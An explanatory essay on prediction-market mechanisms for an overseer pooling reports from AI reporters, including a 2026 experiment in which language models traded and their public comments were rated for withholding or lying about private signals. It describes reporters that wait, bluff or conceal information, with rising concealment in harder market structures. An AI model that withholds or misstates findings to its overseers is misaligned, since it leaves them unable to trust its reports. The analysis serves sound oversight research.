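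The overseer can also ask several questions at once. Chen and colleagues' *Designing Informative Securities* describes a market on whether a candidate will win a presidential election. One trader knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus, an early contest, but not whether the election will go the same way. Another knows whether the two results will match, but not what either will be. If all four combinations are equally likely, each trader puts the candidate's chance of winning the election at 0.5, as in the coin example. If the market also offers a bet on Iowa, the first trader can reveal the result there, and the second can then predict the election. To learn about the election, the organiser has to ask about Iowa too, even if it doesn't care who wins there.

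Securities are claims that pay according to the state of the world. A set of securities is called informative about an event if the set is separable and its final prices determine the event's probability. The number of securities needed depends on what the organiser knows.

- A market with one security for every state is informative whatever the traders know. For a US presidential election, however, it could need more than 2^50 securities, one for each way the states might vote.
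- Even if only one event matters, a market that works for every possible division of information may need almost half as many securities as there are states.
- If the organiser knows which signals each trader might have, and the traders' combined signals identify the state, one security is enough.

The organiser builds this single security by giving every possible signal a different power of ten and asking for the expected total. In the coin example, Alice's heads could count 1 and her tails 10, while Bob's heads count 100 and his tails 1,000. The starting forecast is 555.5. If Alice has heads and reports honestly, she moves it to 551. If Bob has tails and also reports honestly, he then moves it to 1,001, which reveals both coins. This would be an odd question to ask a person, but that may not matter with an AI system.

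If the organiser must choose from a fixed list of natural questions, finding the smallest informative set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reporters can agree on an answer that differs from the one their pooled information would give. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus, and the question about an odd number of heads is their example. It can happen even when no one behaves strategically. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that honest people with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, and in 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that they can reach approximate agreement after a short exchange, however much each of them knows. Neither result implies that the answer they agree on is accurate.

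Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a false consensus cannot occur when the reporters' signals are conditionally independent. Suppose n reporters have made any series of announcements, and none could expect to earn more than ε under the LMSR by revealing its whole signal. Then all the unrevealed information together is worth at most nε, because conditionally independent signals are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This remains true after any announcements.

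In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) reach a similar conclusion for two people, Alice and Bob, under a condition they call rectangle substitutes. The condition concerns listeners who know only that Alice's signal belongs to one set and Bob's to another. For every choice of the two sets, learning Alice's exact signal must be no more useful to a listener who also knows Bob's exact signal than to one who doesn't. Under this condition, any conversation that brings Alice and Bob close to agreement also brings them close to the full-information estimate.

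Whether two probabilities are close depends on the measure. Frongillo and colleagues point out that probabilities of 10^−10 and 10^−2 for a catastrophe are close in squared distance but far apart in relative entropy. Their result covers both measures.

Separability excludes an exact false consensus, but an overseer can still mistake small disagreements for a settled forecast. Suppose an update has 100 modules, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and each of 100 reporters inspects one module. The probability of at least one backdoor starts at 0.634. The question is separable because the answer is "no" in only one state, where every module is clean. If the first reporter finds its module clean, the probability falls only to 0.630. Each signal alone is worth less than 0.005, but together they are worth 0.657 because they settle the question. An overseer who stopped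 after ten clean reports because the forecast had hardly moved would be left with a probability of 0.595.

### What if reporters can buy more information?

An AI system can often run another test if it is willing to spend the computing time. Galanis and Mikhalishchev add this option to Ostrovsky's model by letting traders buy a signal before each report.

In one example, the answer is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Alice knows whether it is even or odd. Bob knows whether it is an extreme value (0 or 3) or a middle one (1 or 2). Whatever they see, both expect 1.5, so honest reports reveal nothing.

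Suppose the answer is 0, and Alice buys a test that is always positive when the answer is 0 and positive half the time otherwise. After a positive result, she lowers her report to 1.2. Bob knows that the answer is 0 or 3. If it were 3, Alice would still have reported 1.5, because the test cannot distinguish 1 from 3. So he moves the report to 0. If the penalty is the squared error, Alice earns 0.81 minus the price of the test, while Bob earns 1.44 and pays nothing.

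Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if every state has a different answer and signals are cheap enough, the traders' reports converge to the truth in every equilibrium, however the initial information is divided. All the information comes out as soon as the cost of signals falls below a certain threshold, but above it the reports may not converge to the truth. The average of the traders' separate opinions, by contrast, improves only gradually as signals get cheaper.

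Questions with repeated answers, such as the one about an odd number of heads, can fail at any positive testing cost. Suppose the reporters have reached a state where the two results with one head have a probability of 0.495 each and the other two 0.005 each. Whatever they see, both reporters put the probability of an odd number at 0.99. Under the LMSR, even a perfect test would earn its buyer only 0.056 on average, so nobody buys it if it costs more. If tests get cheaper, reporters can still get stuck at a consensus closer to certainty. The failure becomes milder, though, because the overseer is left with a forecast of 0.99 that is right 99 per cent of the time, rather than a forecast of 0.5.

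### Acting on a fixed date

An overseer who must decide on a fixed date cannot rely on eventual convergence, because Ostrovsky's theorem does not specify a turn by which the error will be small. Ostrovsky notes that his main model, which describes a stock market, also applies if trading may end at random after any round. In that case, the price approaches the truth only if trading continues for long enough.

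Ostrovsky proves that in a stock market with a fixed number of rounds and a single informed trader, the last price gets close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several informed traders, he has to exclude equilibria in which one trader pushes prices ever further from the truth. A market scoring rule avoids this difficulty, because a reporter that knows it is on its last turn reports honestly.

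The overseer therefore needs every reporter's last paid turn to come before the decision. In the earlier example, a backdoor needs two components, each present half the time, and Alice and Bob inspect one each. The overseer loses 1 by blocking a safe update and 3 by releasing one with a backdoor. If the overseer decides after Bob's turn but Alice has another paid turn later, she stays silent on her first. When Bob finds his component, he reports 0.5 and the overseer blocks the update. The update is safe in half of those cases, or a quarter of all cases. If the overseer instead closes the market after Bob's turn, Alice's first turn is her only one, so she reports honestly and the overseer knows whether the update has a backdoor before deciding.

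## Which changes to the rules reduce waiting and bluffing?

The simplest way to stop reporters from waiting and bluffing is to give each one a single turn. Other remedies keep the later turns but reward them less, compare each report with a number its author cannot influence, or replace the score. Each change has drawbacks, such as lost revisions, larger rewards or weak rewards for late findings. An overseer could also train reporters to be myopic, though that would not change the rules.

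### One report each

If each reporter has one turn, in an order fixed in advance, every report is honest, no matter how the signals are related. But reporters then cannot revise their reports in response to what others find.

Suppose Alice reads the code of an update and finds one of two equally likely routines. The first is a backdoor exactly when the update has network access. The second is a backdoor half the time, regardless of network access. Bob checks for network access, which half of all updates have. Alice reports first and gives a probability of 0.5 for either routine, so Bob can't tell which one she found. He moves the probability to 0.75 if there is network access and to 0.25 if there isn't. If Alice had another turn and had found the first routine, she could then say for certain whether it is a backdoor. If Bob had gone first, her single report would have combined both findings.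 But an overseer can't choose the right order without knowing whose findings will need context from others.

The reporters must also have no control over the order in which they report. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) describes a software company that asks whether a program will come out in March or June. One forecaster gives March a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.7. Under the LMSR with a starting probability of 0.5, the forecaster at 0.4 expects to score 0.020 by reporting first and 0.192 by reporting second. It therefore waits if it can, even though the example assumes that seeing the other report won't change its forecast.

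*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proposes a payment rule that leads reporters to report only once. The overseer scores every report in the usual way but pays each reporter only the lowest of its scores, so a second report can lower the payment but never raise it. Reporters still have to work out the best time to report, and one that finds new evidence after reporting has no reason to reveal it. The overseer must also be able to verify identities, since a reporter could otherwise report again under another name.

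### Sealed reports

The overseer can avoid problems caused by the order of reporting by collecting all reports at once. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) describes a market that works this way for a decision with a deadline. Each reporter states how strongly its evidence favours each answer, without seeing the other reports. The overseer multiplies the prior odds by the factor each reporter states. For example, a positive result from an 80 per cent accurate test multiplies the odds by 4, so two positive results turn even odds into 16 to 1.

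Each reporter is scored as if it had spoken last. It receives the score of the combined forecast minus the score of the forecast without its evidence. A reporter that expects the others to be honest then does best by reporting honestly. The overseer needs to know the prior but not how accurate the reporters are.

If two reporters with independent 80 per cent tests are both paid under the logarithmic score as if they had spoken last, each earns 0.126 on average, or 0.252 in total. A sequential market would pay 0.319 in total, because the first reporter is also paid for the information the two tests share. When the reports are complements, paying both reporters as if they had spoken last costs more than a sequential market. For example, if the question is whether two coins both landed heads and each reporter sees one coin, it costs 0.693 on average, compared with 0.562 in a sequential market.

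As the coin example shows, multiplying the odds gives the right forecast only when the signals are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the overseer has to collect the reporters' findings, not just their odds, and know how to combine them, whereas in a sequential market the reporters combine them. But the overseer can use sealed findings to answer questions on which a sequential market gets stuck, such as whether the two coins match.

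Sealed reports also prevent reporters from building on each other's work. If one reporter finds a suspicious routine, the others don't hear about it in time to run a different test.

### Paying for early information without a race

When signals are substitutes, reporters have no reason to wait, but they may spend too much on being first. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention "courtsiders", who are paid to attend tennis matches and send back the score a few seconds before the broadcast shows it, and a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a signal's round-trip time from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. The traders who had the information first made money, but everyone else would have had it moments later.

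In this model, reporters choose how much effort to put into finding the answer, and only the first to report it receives the prize. Suppose the answer is worth 1 to the overseer, the prize is also 1, and a search that is certain to succeed costs one third. Half the effort gives a 50% chance of success. If one reporter does the full search, the net benefit is 0.67. If three compete, each does the full search in equilibrium, and their combined cost of 1 reduces the net benefit to zero.

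As a remedy, Schoenebeck and colleagues pay each reporter for the improvement it makes for as long as the improvement lasts. Reporter i receives

∫ [S(p(t)) − S(p₋ᵢ(t))] h(t) dt,

where p(t) is the forecast at time t, p₋ᵢ(t) is what the forecast would be without i's report, S is the score once the answer is known, and h(t) is how much an accurate forecast matters at time t.

Suppose a forecast is equally useful at every moment of the next hour, and two reporters learn the answer for certain, one a minute before the other. Under the LMSR with a starting probability of 0.5, the earlier reporter earns 0.693. Under the new rule it earns a sixtieth of that, 0.012, because the other reporter would have supplied the same answer a minute later. Speeding up its search to gain that minute is no longer worthwhile.

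The same payment removes a motive for delay. In an ordinary market with a prior of 0.02, tests that are 80 per cent accurate and the quadratic score, the third report has the highest expected payment, so a reporter that expects to be first will wait. Under the new rule, a reporter that goes first also earns the higher value its evidence gains once others have reported, so waiting only shortens the period for which it is paid.

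Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and immediately, and no other common level of effort would give a higher total benefit. The proof assumes that each reporter reports once, that their signals are equally informative and conditionally independent, and that effort has diminishing returns. The payments no longer cancel along the chain, so their total is no longer capped. The overseer must also keep a separate hypothetical forecast for every reporter.

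### Making later reports worth less

An overseer who wants reporters to revise their forecasts can allow later reports but discount the payments for them. Chen and colleagues analyse a market in which Alice and Bob alternate without a fixed last turn. Payments for their first turns count in full, those for their second are multiplied by δ, those for their third by δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1.

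When signals are conditionally independent, informative and distinct, reporting honestly at once is still the only equilibrium, because discounting reduces only what a dishonest reporter could earn later. For unconditionally independent signals, Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the information deficit, the average distance between the current forecast and the forecast based on all the signals.

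Let D₀ be the starting deficit, which is also the total that honest reporters would earn. In any equilibrium, Alice earns at least what she would earn as the only reporter, since she could report honestly on her first turn and then stop. Bob also earns at least what he would earn alone, because of all the first reports Alice could make, silence leaves him the least to earn. Together they earn at least C × D₀, where C is the complementarity coefficient.

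The first two turns pay D₀ − D₂ in total, and all later turns together pay at most δD₂. Therefore

C × D₀ ≤ D₀ − D₂ + δD₂, which gives (1 − δ) D₂ ≤ (1 − C) D₀.

Applied to the first k pairs of turns, the same steps give

(1 − δᵏ) D₂ₖ ≤ (1 − C) D₀,

as long as no pair of turns makes the forecast worse on average. The signals remain independent after these turns, so the argument can start again from there. Its new coefficient may be lower, so Chen and colleagues use Ĉ, the smallest value the coefficient reaches during play. If k is chosen so that δᵏ = Ĉ², each block of 2k turns divides the deficit by at least 1 + Ĉ. After n turns,

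Dₙ ≤ D₀ × δ^(rn), with r = ln(1 + Ĉ) / (4 ln(1/Ĉ)).

The limit falls exponentially, and faster when the discount is steeper (a smaller δ) or the signals are less complementary (a larger Ĉ). For the question of whether two coins both landed heads, the coefficient starts at 0.77 and cannot drop below 0.76, whatever the reporters reveal, so the limit halves about every 12 turns if δ is 0.9 and every 2 turns if δ is 0.5. The formula gives no guarantee if Ĉ is zero, as it is when the question is whether the coins match.

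### Why a discounted bluff can still pay

The theorem guarantees that the forecast converges to the full-information probability, but not that Alice's first report is honest. In the game about two heads, if Alice has tails and Bob trusts her, she can earn an infinite payment by reporting 0.5, as if she had heads. Multiplying that payment by δ leaves it infinite, so no discount makes full honesty an equilibrium.

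A discount makes bluffing rarer. In the restricted game, Alice can only tell the truth or act as if she had heads. When she has tails, she bluffs one time in three without a discount, and one time in fifteen if the overseer halves the payment for her second turn. Bob then trusts a report of 0.5 more, so when he has heads he moves the probability to 0.94 instead of 0.75.

Silence is easier to discourage than bluffing. If Bob expects Alice to stay silent, she earns 0.347δ on average by doing so, compared with 0.216 for honesty, so honesty earns more when δ is below 0.62. The overseer can also make the gain from a bluff finite by requiring all probabilities to be between 0.01 and 0.99. A believed bluff then earns less than the truth if δ is below about 0.30.

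### How steep must the discount be?

Ban attaches the discount to each report's score instead of to the difference between two scores. Let wᵢ be the weight of report i, with weights that fall over time. Chen and colleagues pay

wᵢ × [S(new) − S(old)],

whereas Ban pays

wᵢ × S(new) − wᵢ₋₁ × S(old).

The overseer credits each report's score to its author and subtracts it from the next reporter's payment at the same weight. The intermediate payments cancel again, and the overseer's expected loss stays bounded. The method requires scores that are never positive. As a side effect, a reporter that merely repeats the current forecast earns a small amount, because the penalty attached to that forecast has shrunk. Ban suggests paying this amount automatically. Deducting it would restore the earlier version of the rule.

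For Alice's first report to be honest, its weight must exceed the weight of Bob's report by a large enough factor. Ban shows that this factor must be at least

(the expected damage to Bob's score from a false report) / (the expected cost of the false report to Alice's own score)

for every signal she might have and every false report she might make. In the two-heads game with a squared-error penalty, an Alice with tails loses 0.25 by reporting 0.5. If Bob has heads, he moves to 1 instead of 0, which adds 1 to his penalty, and this happens half the time. The required factor is 0.5/0.25 = 2. Under the logarithmic score, it is infinite.

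Ban argues that the earlier version of the discount fails to secure honesty because it gives the old and new scores the same weight. But in the coin game, the choice of score matters more than the version of the discount. With the squared-error penalty, the earlier version also deters the bluff if Alice's second turn has at most half the weight of her first. With the logarithmic score, neither version deters it.

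The logarithmic score causes less trouble when reporters estimate a quantity, such as a company's earnings, with normally distributed errors. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally accurate and nobody has prior information. Ban finds that they are honest without any discount if the correlation ρ between their errors is at least −0.5. Below that, their errors offset each other so well that their estimates are complements, and the required factor is 1/(2(1 + ρ)). This is 2 at a correlation of −0.75 and 5 at −0.9. At −1, the average of the two estimates is exactly right, and no discount is steep enough. In this setting, the quadratic score always needs a discount to keep them honest.

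With more reporters, the overseer must choose weights so that the condition holds between each reporter's consecutive turns, treating everyone who speaks in between as one Bob. If each report has half the weight of the one before, the tenth has 1/512 of the weight of the first. A reporter that discovers something important late then has little reason to investigate further or run another test.

The overseer may not know how the signals are related, and so cannot calculate the smallest sufficient discount. Ban advises discounting by the number of reports instead of by time, so that the discount is strongest when news prompts many reports in quick succession, though he calls this advice partly speculative. The overseer could restore the original weight at unannounced times during quiet periods.

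### Paying every reporter separately

Ban also considers paying every reporter the full score of the final forecast. Each reporter then earns more when that forecast is more accurate, so none gains by misleading the others. But they have no reason to report early, and a reporter that knows nothing earns as much as the best informed. The overseer's cost also grows with the number of reporters. If the overseer refused to pay for reports that repeat the current probability, uninformed reporters would change it slightly to look informed.

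Ghoneim and Williamson aim for a stronger guarantee, that honesty is a reporter's best choice even if others manipulate the market. They identify three conditions under which an ordinary market scoring rule makes reporters truthful:

- Reporters speak in a predefined order.
- Each reports once and cannot influence the others in any other way.
- Each believes that taking account of others' views will not reduce its own expected payment.

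They then change the payments so that the overseer can drop these conditions. The overseer compares each report with whichever other report would give its author the highest expected payment, which removes the advantage of a good place in the order. In the software example, the forecaster at 0.4 expects a payment of 0.192 whether it speaks before or after the one at 0.7.

To stop reporters from misleading each other, the overseer asks each one for a private estimate, formed before hearing from anyone else, and a final estimate. It pays only for each reporter's last report, which it compares with other reporters' private estimates. A bluff may distort the others' final estimates, but these no longer affect the bluffer's payment.

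Because one reporter's reward is no longer deducted from the next one's, the overseer has to bear a possible loss for every reporter. If all probabilities must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, an overseer using an ordinary LMSR that starts at 0.5 can lose at most 0.683. Under Ghoneim and Williamson's rules, an overseer with ten reporters can lose 46. They argue that this is the smallest loss that allows an overseer to drop the conditions.

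The guarantee depends on Ghoneim and Williamson's assumption that the timing of a report does not affect what the reporter learns from others. This assumption excludes much of the problem. In the game about two heads, Alice would still wait for Bob's report, because she could then state the answer with certainty and earn a better score.

Their last rule, which also drops the third condition, has a further flaw because it scores the private and final estimates separately and awards the larger score once the answer is known. Suppose all the other private estimates are 0.5. A reporter with no information can submit 0.01 as its private estimate and 0.99 as its final one. It then scores 0.683 whatever the answer is, whereas honest reports of 0.5 would score 0.

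### Can a different score turn complements into substitutes?

If the overseer could always find a score that makes the reporters' signals strict strong substitutes, everyone would rush to report and no other remedy would be necessary. Chen and Waggoner call such a design "somewhat of a holy grail for prediction markets" and prove that it is not always possible, using the counterexample described earlier of whether two coins match. They obtain more positive results for making signals complements, which is the opposite of what an overseer wants.

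For some questions, a suitable score does exist. When the question is whether both coins landed heads, the overseer can score a report x, the probability of "yes", as follows:

S(x, no) = −x(1 − ln x)

S(x, yes) = 1 − x(1 − ln x) − ½(ln x)²

If a reporter believes the probability is p and reports x, its expected score changes with x at the rate (−ln x)(p/x − 1). As with the logarithmic score, this rate is positive below p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at x = p and the score is strictly proper. Under this score the first coin is worth 0.353 and the second 0.233, whereas under the LMSR they are worth 0.216 and 0.347.

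If Alice has tails and Bob trusts her, she now expects 0.597 from honesty, 0.250 from bluffing, and 0.423 from silence if Bob treats it as uninformative. With heads, she expects 0.110 from honesty and 0.043 from silence. Bluffing is no longer her best option because the penalty for being certain of a wrong "yes" is only 1 under this score, so she can't gain an infinite amount by correcting Bob's error.

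The overseer can find this score only if it knows that "yes" requires both components, and it would need a different score for a question with another structure.

### Parimutuel markets

An overseer could also replace the scoring rule with a dynamic parimutuel market, where the winners share the pool. The organiser pays only for some initial shares, and traders supply the rest. But this design creates more opportunities for bluffing than the LMSR does.

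If traders hold y shares in "yes" and n shares in "no", the pool contains √(y² + n²), and the market probability of "yes" is y²/(y² + n²). A winning share pays 1/√π, where π is the final market probability of the true answer, so it pays 2 if π is 0.25 and 1 if π is 1. A trader who has bought shares in the right answer therefore earns more if later traders fail to recognise that it is right.

Lin and Chen's *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* studies two traders, Alice and Bob, who have conditionally independent tests and a prior of 0.5. If the market also starts at 0.5 and each trades once, there is an equilibrium in which neither misleads the other. Alice still reveals her belief only indirectly. If her test is 60 per cent accurate and Bob's is 80 per cent accurate, a positive result raises her own belief to 0.6, but she moves the market probability only to 0.56. With a weaker test, she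 might not trade at all.

At some other starting probabilities, Alice gains by bluffing even though she trades only once. If shares in "yes" are so cheap that she would buy them after either test result, she can buy fewer after a positive result to make it look negative. Bob then leaves the probability of "yes" lower than he otherwise would, and each of her shares pays more if the answer is yes.

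Lin and Chen find that, with the same 60 and 80 per cent tests, a second turn gives Alice a reason to pretend that her positive result was negative, even when the starting probability is 0.5. Under the LMSR, immediate honesty would be the only equilibrium for these signals.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report each | A fixed order and verified identities | Honest reports for any signals | No revision, and a forecast that may depend on the order |
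| Sealed reports, with payment as if last | An overseer who can combine the findings | An honest equilibrium with no advantage from timing | Reporters cannot build on each other's findings, and complements cost more |
| Payment for improvement over time | One report each and equally informative, conditionally independent signals | An equilibrium with prompt, honest reports and no wasteful race | No cap on the total from cancelling payments, and a hypothetical forecast for every reporter |
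| Discounted LMSR | For the bound, two alternating reporters with unconditionally independent signals | Exponential convergence, but not honest first reports | Weak rewards for late information |
| Weights that fall with each report | A finite and known limit on the gain from misleading others | Prompt honesty if the weights fall fast enough | Very small weights after many reports |
| Full final score for everyone | Reporters who care only about their payment | An honest equilibrium | No reason to hurry, and payment for reporters that contribute nothing |
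| Rules of Ghoneim and Williamson | Waiting teaches a reporter nothing | Honesty even if others manipulate, except under the flawed last rule | A possible loss that grows with the number of reporters |
| A score that makes signals substitutes | Known relations between the signals | A rush to report if the signals are strict strong substitutes | A new design for each kind of question, and none for some |
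| Dynamic parimutuel market | Traders who put in their own money | No general guarantee of honesty, even with one trade each | Some initial shares, and more opportunities for bluffing |

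## Do people and AI agents wait or bluff in practice?

In laboratory markets with a fixed order of turns, people wait more when they have a theoretical reason to, but they do not bluff more. The evidence on AI agents is less direct. Galanis studied whether language models conceal their private information in public comments, but the theory is about concealment in trades, which he did not measure. Many of his markets also failed simply because the models could not work out what the other traders' moves revealed.

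### People in laboratories and open markets

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran laboratory markets under several versions of the market scoring rule, some with a fixed trading order and others with no set structure. With a fixed order, participants delayed more when their information was complementary, and the price took longer to reflect what they knew. Both findings agree with the theory.

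Jian and Sami also tested the prediction that complementary information would lead to more bluffing, and found no support for it. This fits a proof, published a year later, that Alice stays silent on her first turn in every equilibrium of the Alice-Bob-Alice game with independent signals. Jian and Sami were comparing kinds of market, so their result doesn't show that people never bluffed.

In the unstructured markets, prices were less accurate and the theory's predictions failed. Whether participants stated probabilities or traded shares made no significant difference.

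Private information can also fail to reach the price. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, estimated that prices in 664 experimental markets reflected public information almost completely but less than half of the private information. This could be because informed traders held back or because other traders failed to read their trades, and the estimate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

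Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer from the trades what each trader knows. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, did this for an LMSR market that ran for a year and a half and paid participants about £70,000. Suppose a trader stops buying when the price reaches 0.6. If she returns to find it at 0.8 and pushes it back down, she is probably acting on her own valuation. Bossaerts and colleagues looked for traders who behaved this way consistently within a market. These traders' moves made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and their larger moves helped more. The other traders' moves made prices worse, as random trading would. In the published version (2024), Bossaerts and colleagues add that the informed group earned more on average than a theoretical minimum for informed traders.

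The method treats the price at which a trader stops as her belief, so it assumes that she neither withholds nor bluffs. If Alice falsely reports 0.2, watches Bob move the probability to 0.5 and then raises it to 0.94, the method would tend to classify her as uninformed, because she moved the price further from her own earlier report.

According to a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors, described in the Jerusalem Post, about 3 per cent of traders on Polymarket, a large betting platform, accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer between 2023 and 2025. These traders tended to be the first to react to news. We would expect traders to rush when others are about to receive the same news, so we can't tell from this what they do with information that nobody else will get.

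### Three language models and a company's profits

In Galanis's experiment, three language models trade on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on whether sales exceed 1 million in each of three countries, A, B and C. Each country's result is independent of the others and equally likely to be yes or no. The traders start with £1,000 each and take turns in a fixed order. They all know how the answer depends on the three results and which trader knows which results.

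Galanis created four versions of the problem, which he calls structures. The last column gives the price of a "yes" share after each trader's first turn if everyone is honest.

| Structure | Each trader knows | "Yes" requires | Results in A, B and C | Correct answer | Honest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two yeses | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One country | Three yeses | Yes, yes, no | No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
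| Hard | One country | Three yeses | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very Hard | Two countries | Exactly two yeses | Yes, yes, yes | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the Very Hard structure, trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. Trader 3 has to work out C from the first two traders' prices, which are both 0.5. Trader 1's price shows that B and C are not both noes, because trader 1 would then have known that the answer was no. If C were a no, trader 2 could therefore have concluded that B was a yes. Since A is also a yes, that would have made exactly two yeses, and trader 2 would have moved the price to 1. Trader 2 left it at 0.5, so trader 3 can infer that C is a yes, which makes three yeses and the answer no.

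The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one trader acting in each round. Galanis also varied the starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), whether traders could post public comments, and their instructions. Under the myopic prompt, each trader was to maximise its expected payoff in the current round and ignore later ones. Under the strategic prompt, it was to maximise its expected payoff summed over all rounds and consider how its trade would affect the others' beliefs. Every trader could write private notes to read on its next turn, which gave it a way to carry out a plan.

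In January 2026, twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, played 1,772 markets. They then played another 1,728 with a prompt that summarised the first wave's results. In April, Galanis ran 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the most capable models at the time.

### Did the traders have a reason to wait?

In the first three structures, each trader holds one of three independent facts, so the signals are unconditionally independent, and they are complements under the LMSR. The table shows how much a fact is worth on average, in pounds, depending on when its holder reveals it. It assumes the market starts at the prior and everyone reveals everything honestly.

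| Structure | Revealed first | Revealed second | Revealed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Medium and Hard | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| Very Hard | 14 | 52 | 0 |

A trader with a second turn thus has a reason to wait in the first three structures. The reason is less clear in the Very Hard structure, because the traders' information overlaps. Any two traders together know all three results, so a trader benefits from speaking after one other trader has revealed everything, but not after both have.

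In three-round markets, by contrast, each trader acts only once and does best by being honest. These markets could serve as a baseline for how traders behave when they have no motive to withhold information.

Most markets start at a price different from the prior probability of "yes", which is 0.5 in the Easy structure, 0.125 in the Medium and Hard ones and 0.375 in the Very Hard one. In those markets, a first trader who wants to hide its signal should still trade, to move the price to the prior. An early trade therefore doesn't prove that the trader was honest, and one also has to look at where the price ends up.

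All four questions are separable, so a false consensus cannot last among perfectly rational traders. Galanis therefore predicted that the structure, the prompt and the number of rounds would not affect the final price.

### Accuracy fell where traders had to reason about each other

The final price depended heavily on the structure. In the median January market, it implied a probability for the correct answer of almost 1 in the Easy and Medium structures, 0.73 in the Hard one and 0.5 in the Very Hard one. The next table shows how many markets ended within 0.1 of the truth, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 away from the truth. The rest ended in between.

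| Structure | January: right | January: near 0.5 | January: confidently wrong | April: right | April: near 0.5 | April: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

The April models did better than the January models in the first three structures. In the Very Hard one they found the answer no more often, but they were confidently wrong much less often and usually left the price near 0.5. This is better for an overseer, because a forecast of 0.5 at least doesn't mislead.

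Withholding cannot explain these failures, because they also occurred in the three-round markets, where nobody had a later turn to save information for. A market that always ended at 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 0.25. The three-round January markets did worse, with errors of 0.387 in the Hard structure and 0.464 in the Very Hard one. Even the April models had errors of 0.263 and 0.358. Longer markets were not reliably more accurate.

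Galanis compares the models with people, who in similar experiments rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The Very Hard structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out the colour of their own hat from what the others don't say. Each of the January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately in a separate session, but none seemed to recognise it in their trading notes.

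Each structure had only one set of results, so a habit of buying "yes" could look like skill. The least capable teams pushed the price to about 0.75 in both the Hard structure, where the answer was yes, and the Very Hard one, where it was no, so their better score in the Hard structure probably had little to do with reasoning.

### Instructions to think ahead changed little

The strategic prompt had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final price. Galanis points out that traders may have planned ahead as instructed and still revealed everything by the end, as the theory predicts, or they may have been unable to plan at all.

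The final price is also a poor way to detect waiting. Silence and honesty can lead to the same final forecast and differ only before that, as the information deficits in the two-coin game showed. In the three-round markets, which were a third of the total, both prompts call for the same trade, so those markets could not have shown a difference.

The null result is more informative for the Very Hard structure than for the Hard one. Galanis measures error as −ln(p), where p is the final price of the correct answer. In the Very Hard structure, the median error was 0.69 and the smallest change the experiment could detect was 0.36. In the Hard structure, the median error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so the experiment might have missed the effect of even a prompt that made the typical market perfectly accurate.

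### The third trader made money, but not by waiting

On average, the first trader lost £57.70, the second lost £99.80 and the third gained £19.70. The third trader would also have come out ahead if everyone had been honest. Galanis calculates that the three would then have gained an average of £9, £14 and £52. In three of the four structures, an honest third trader settles the question and is paid for moving the price all the way to the answer. The third trader's better result therefore does not by itself show the second-mover advantage that independent signals should produce.

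The losses come from bad forecasts, since traders under the LMSR lose money as a group when the market ends further from the truth than it began. These losses were large compared with the reward for waiting, which by the calculation above averages £22 for a trader in the Easy structure who reveals its fact last instead of first. A model that misreads the others' trades can gain more by reading them correctly than by timing its own.

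More capable models earned more. Galanis measured capability with an index that combines tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. A trader's profit rose by about £14 for each extra point in its own score and fell by about £11 for each extra point in its team's average. Only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit on average.

### What the public comments concealed

To find out whether the models tried to act strategically, Galanis compared their public comments with their private notes in three ways.

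Galanis first counted words. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the note was longer in 94 per cent of cases. He calls the gap information hoarding, but length is weak evidence of hoarding. The notes had to serve as the trader's memory, so they contained calculations and plans. A trader can also reveal its whole signal in six words, such as "Sales in A exceeded 1 million".

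The second measure, cosine similarity, is higher when the two texts share more of their words. It has a similar weakness, because a comment can share nearly all of a note's words and still say the opposite.

The third measure is the most relevant to this question. Gemini 3 Flash read every comment and judged whether it revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Galanis treated these as steps on one scale, from revealing to withholding to lying, and estimated what moved comments along it. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the traders, so it judged some comments written by copies of itself. The estimates also don't separate a rise in lying from a rise in withholding, because they describe movement along the whole scale.

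The strategic prompt had no detectable effect on this measure either, but comments tended to be more concealing in the three harder structures than in the Easy one. Compared with the Easy structure, the odds of a more concealing comment were about 3.3 times as high in the Medium structure, 2.5 times as high in the Hard one and 3.9 times as high in the Very Hard one.

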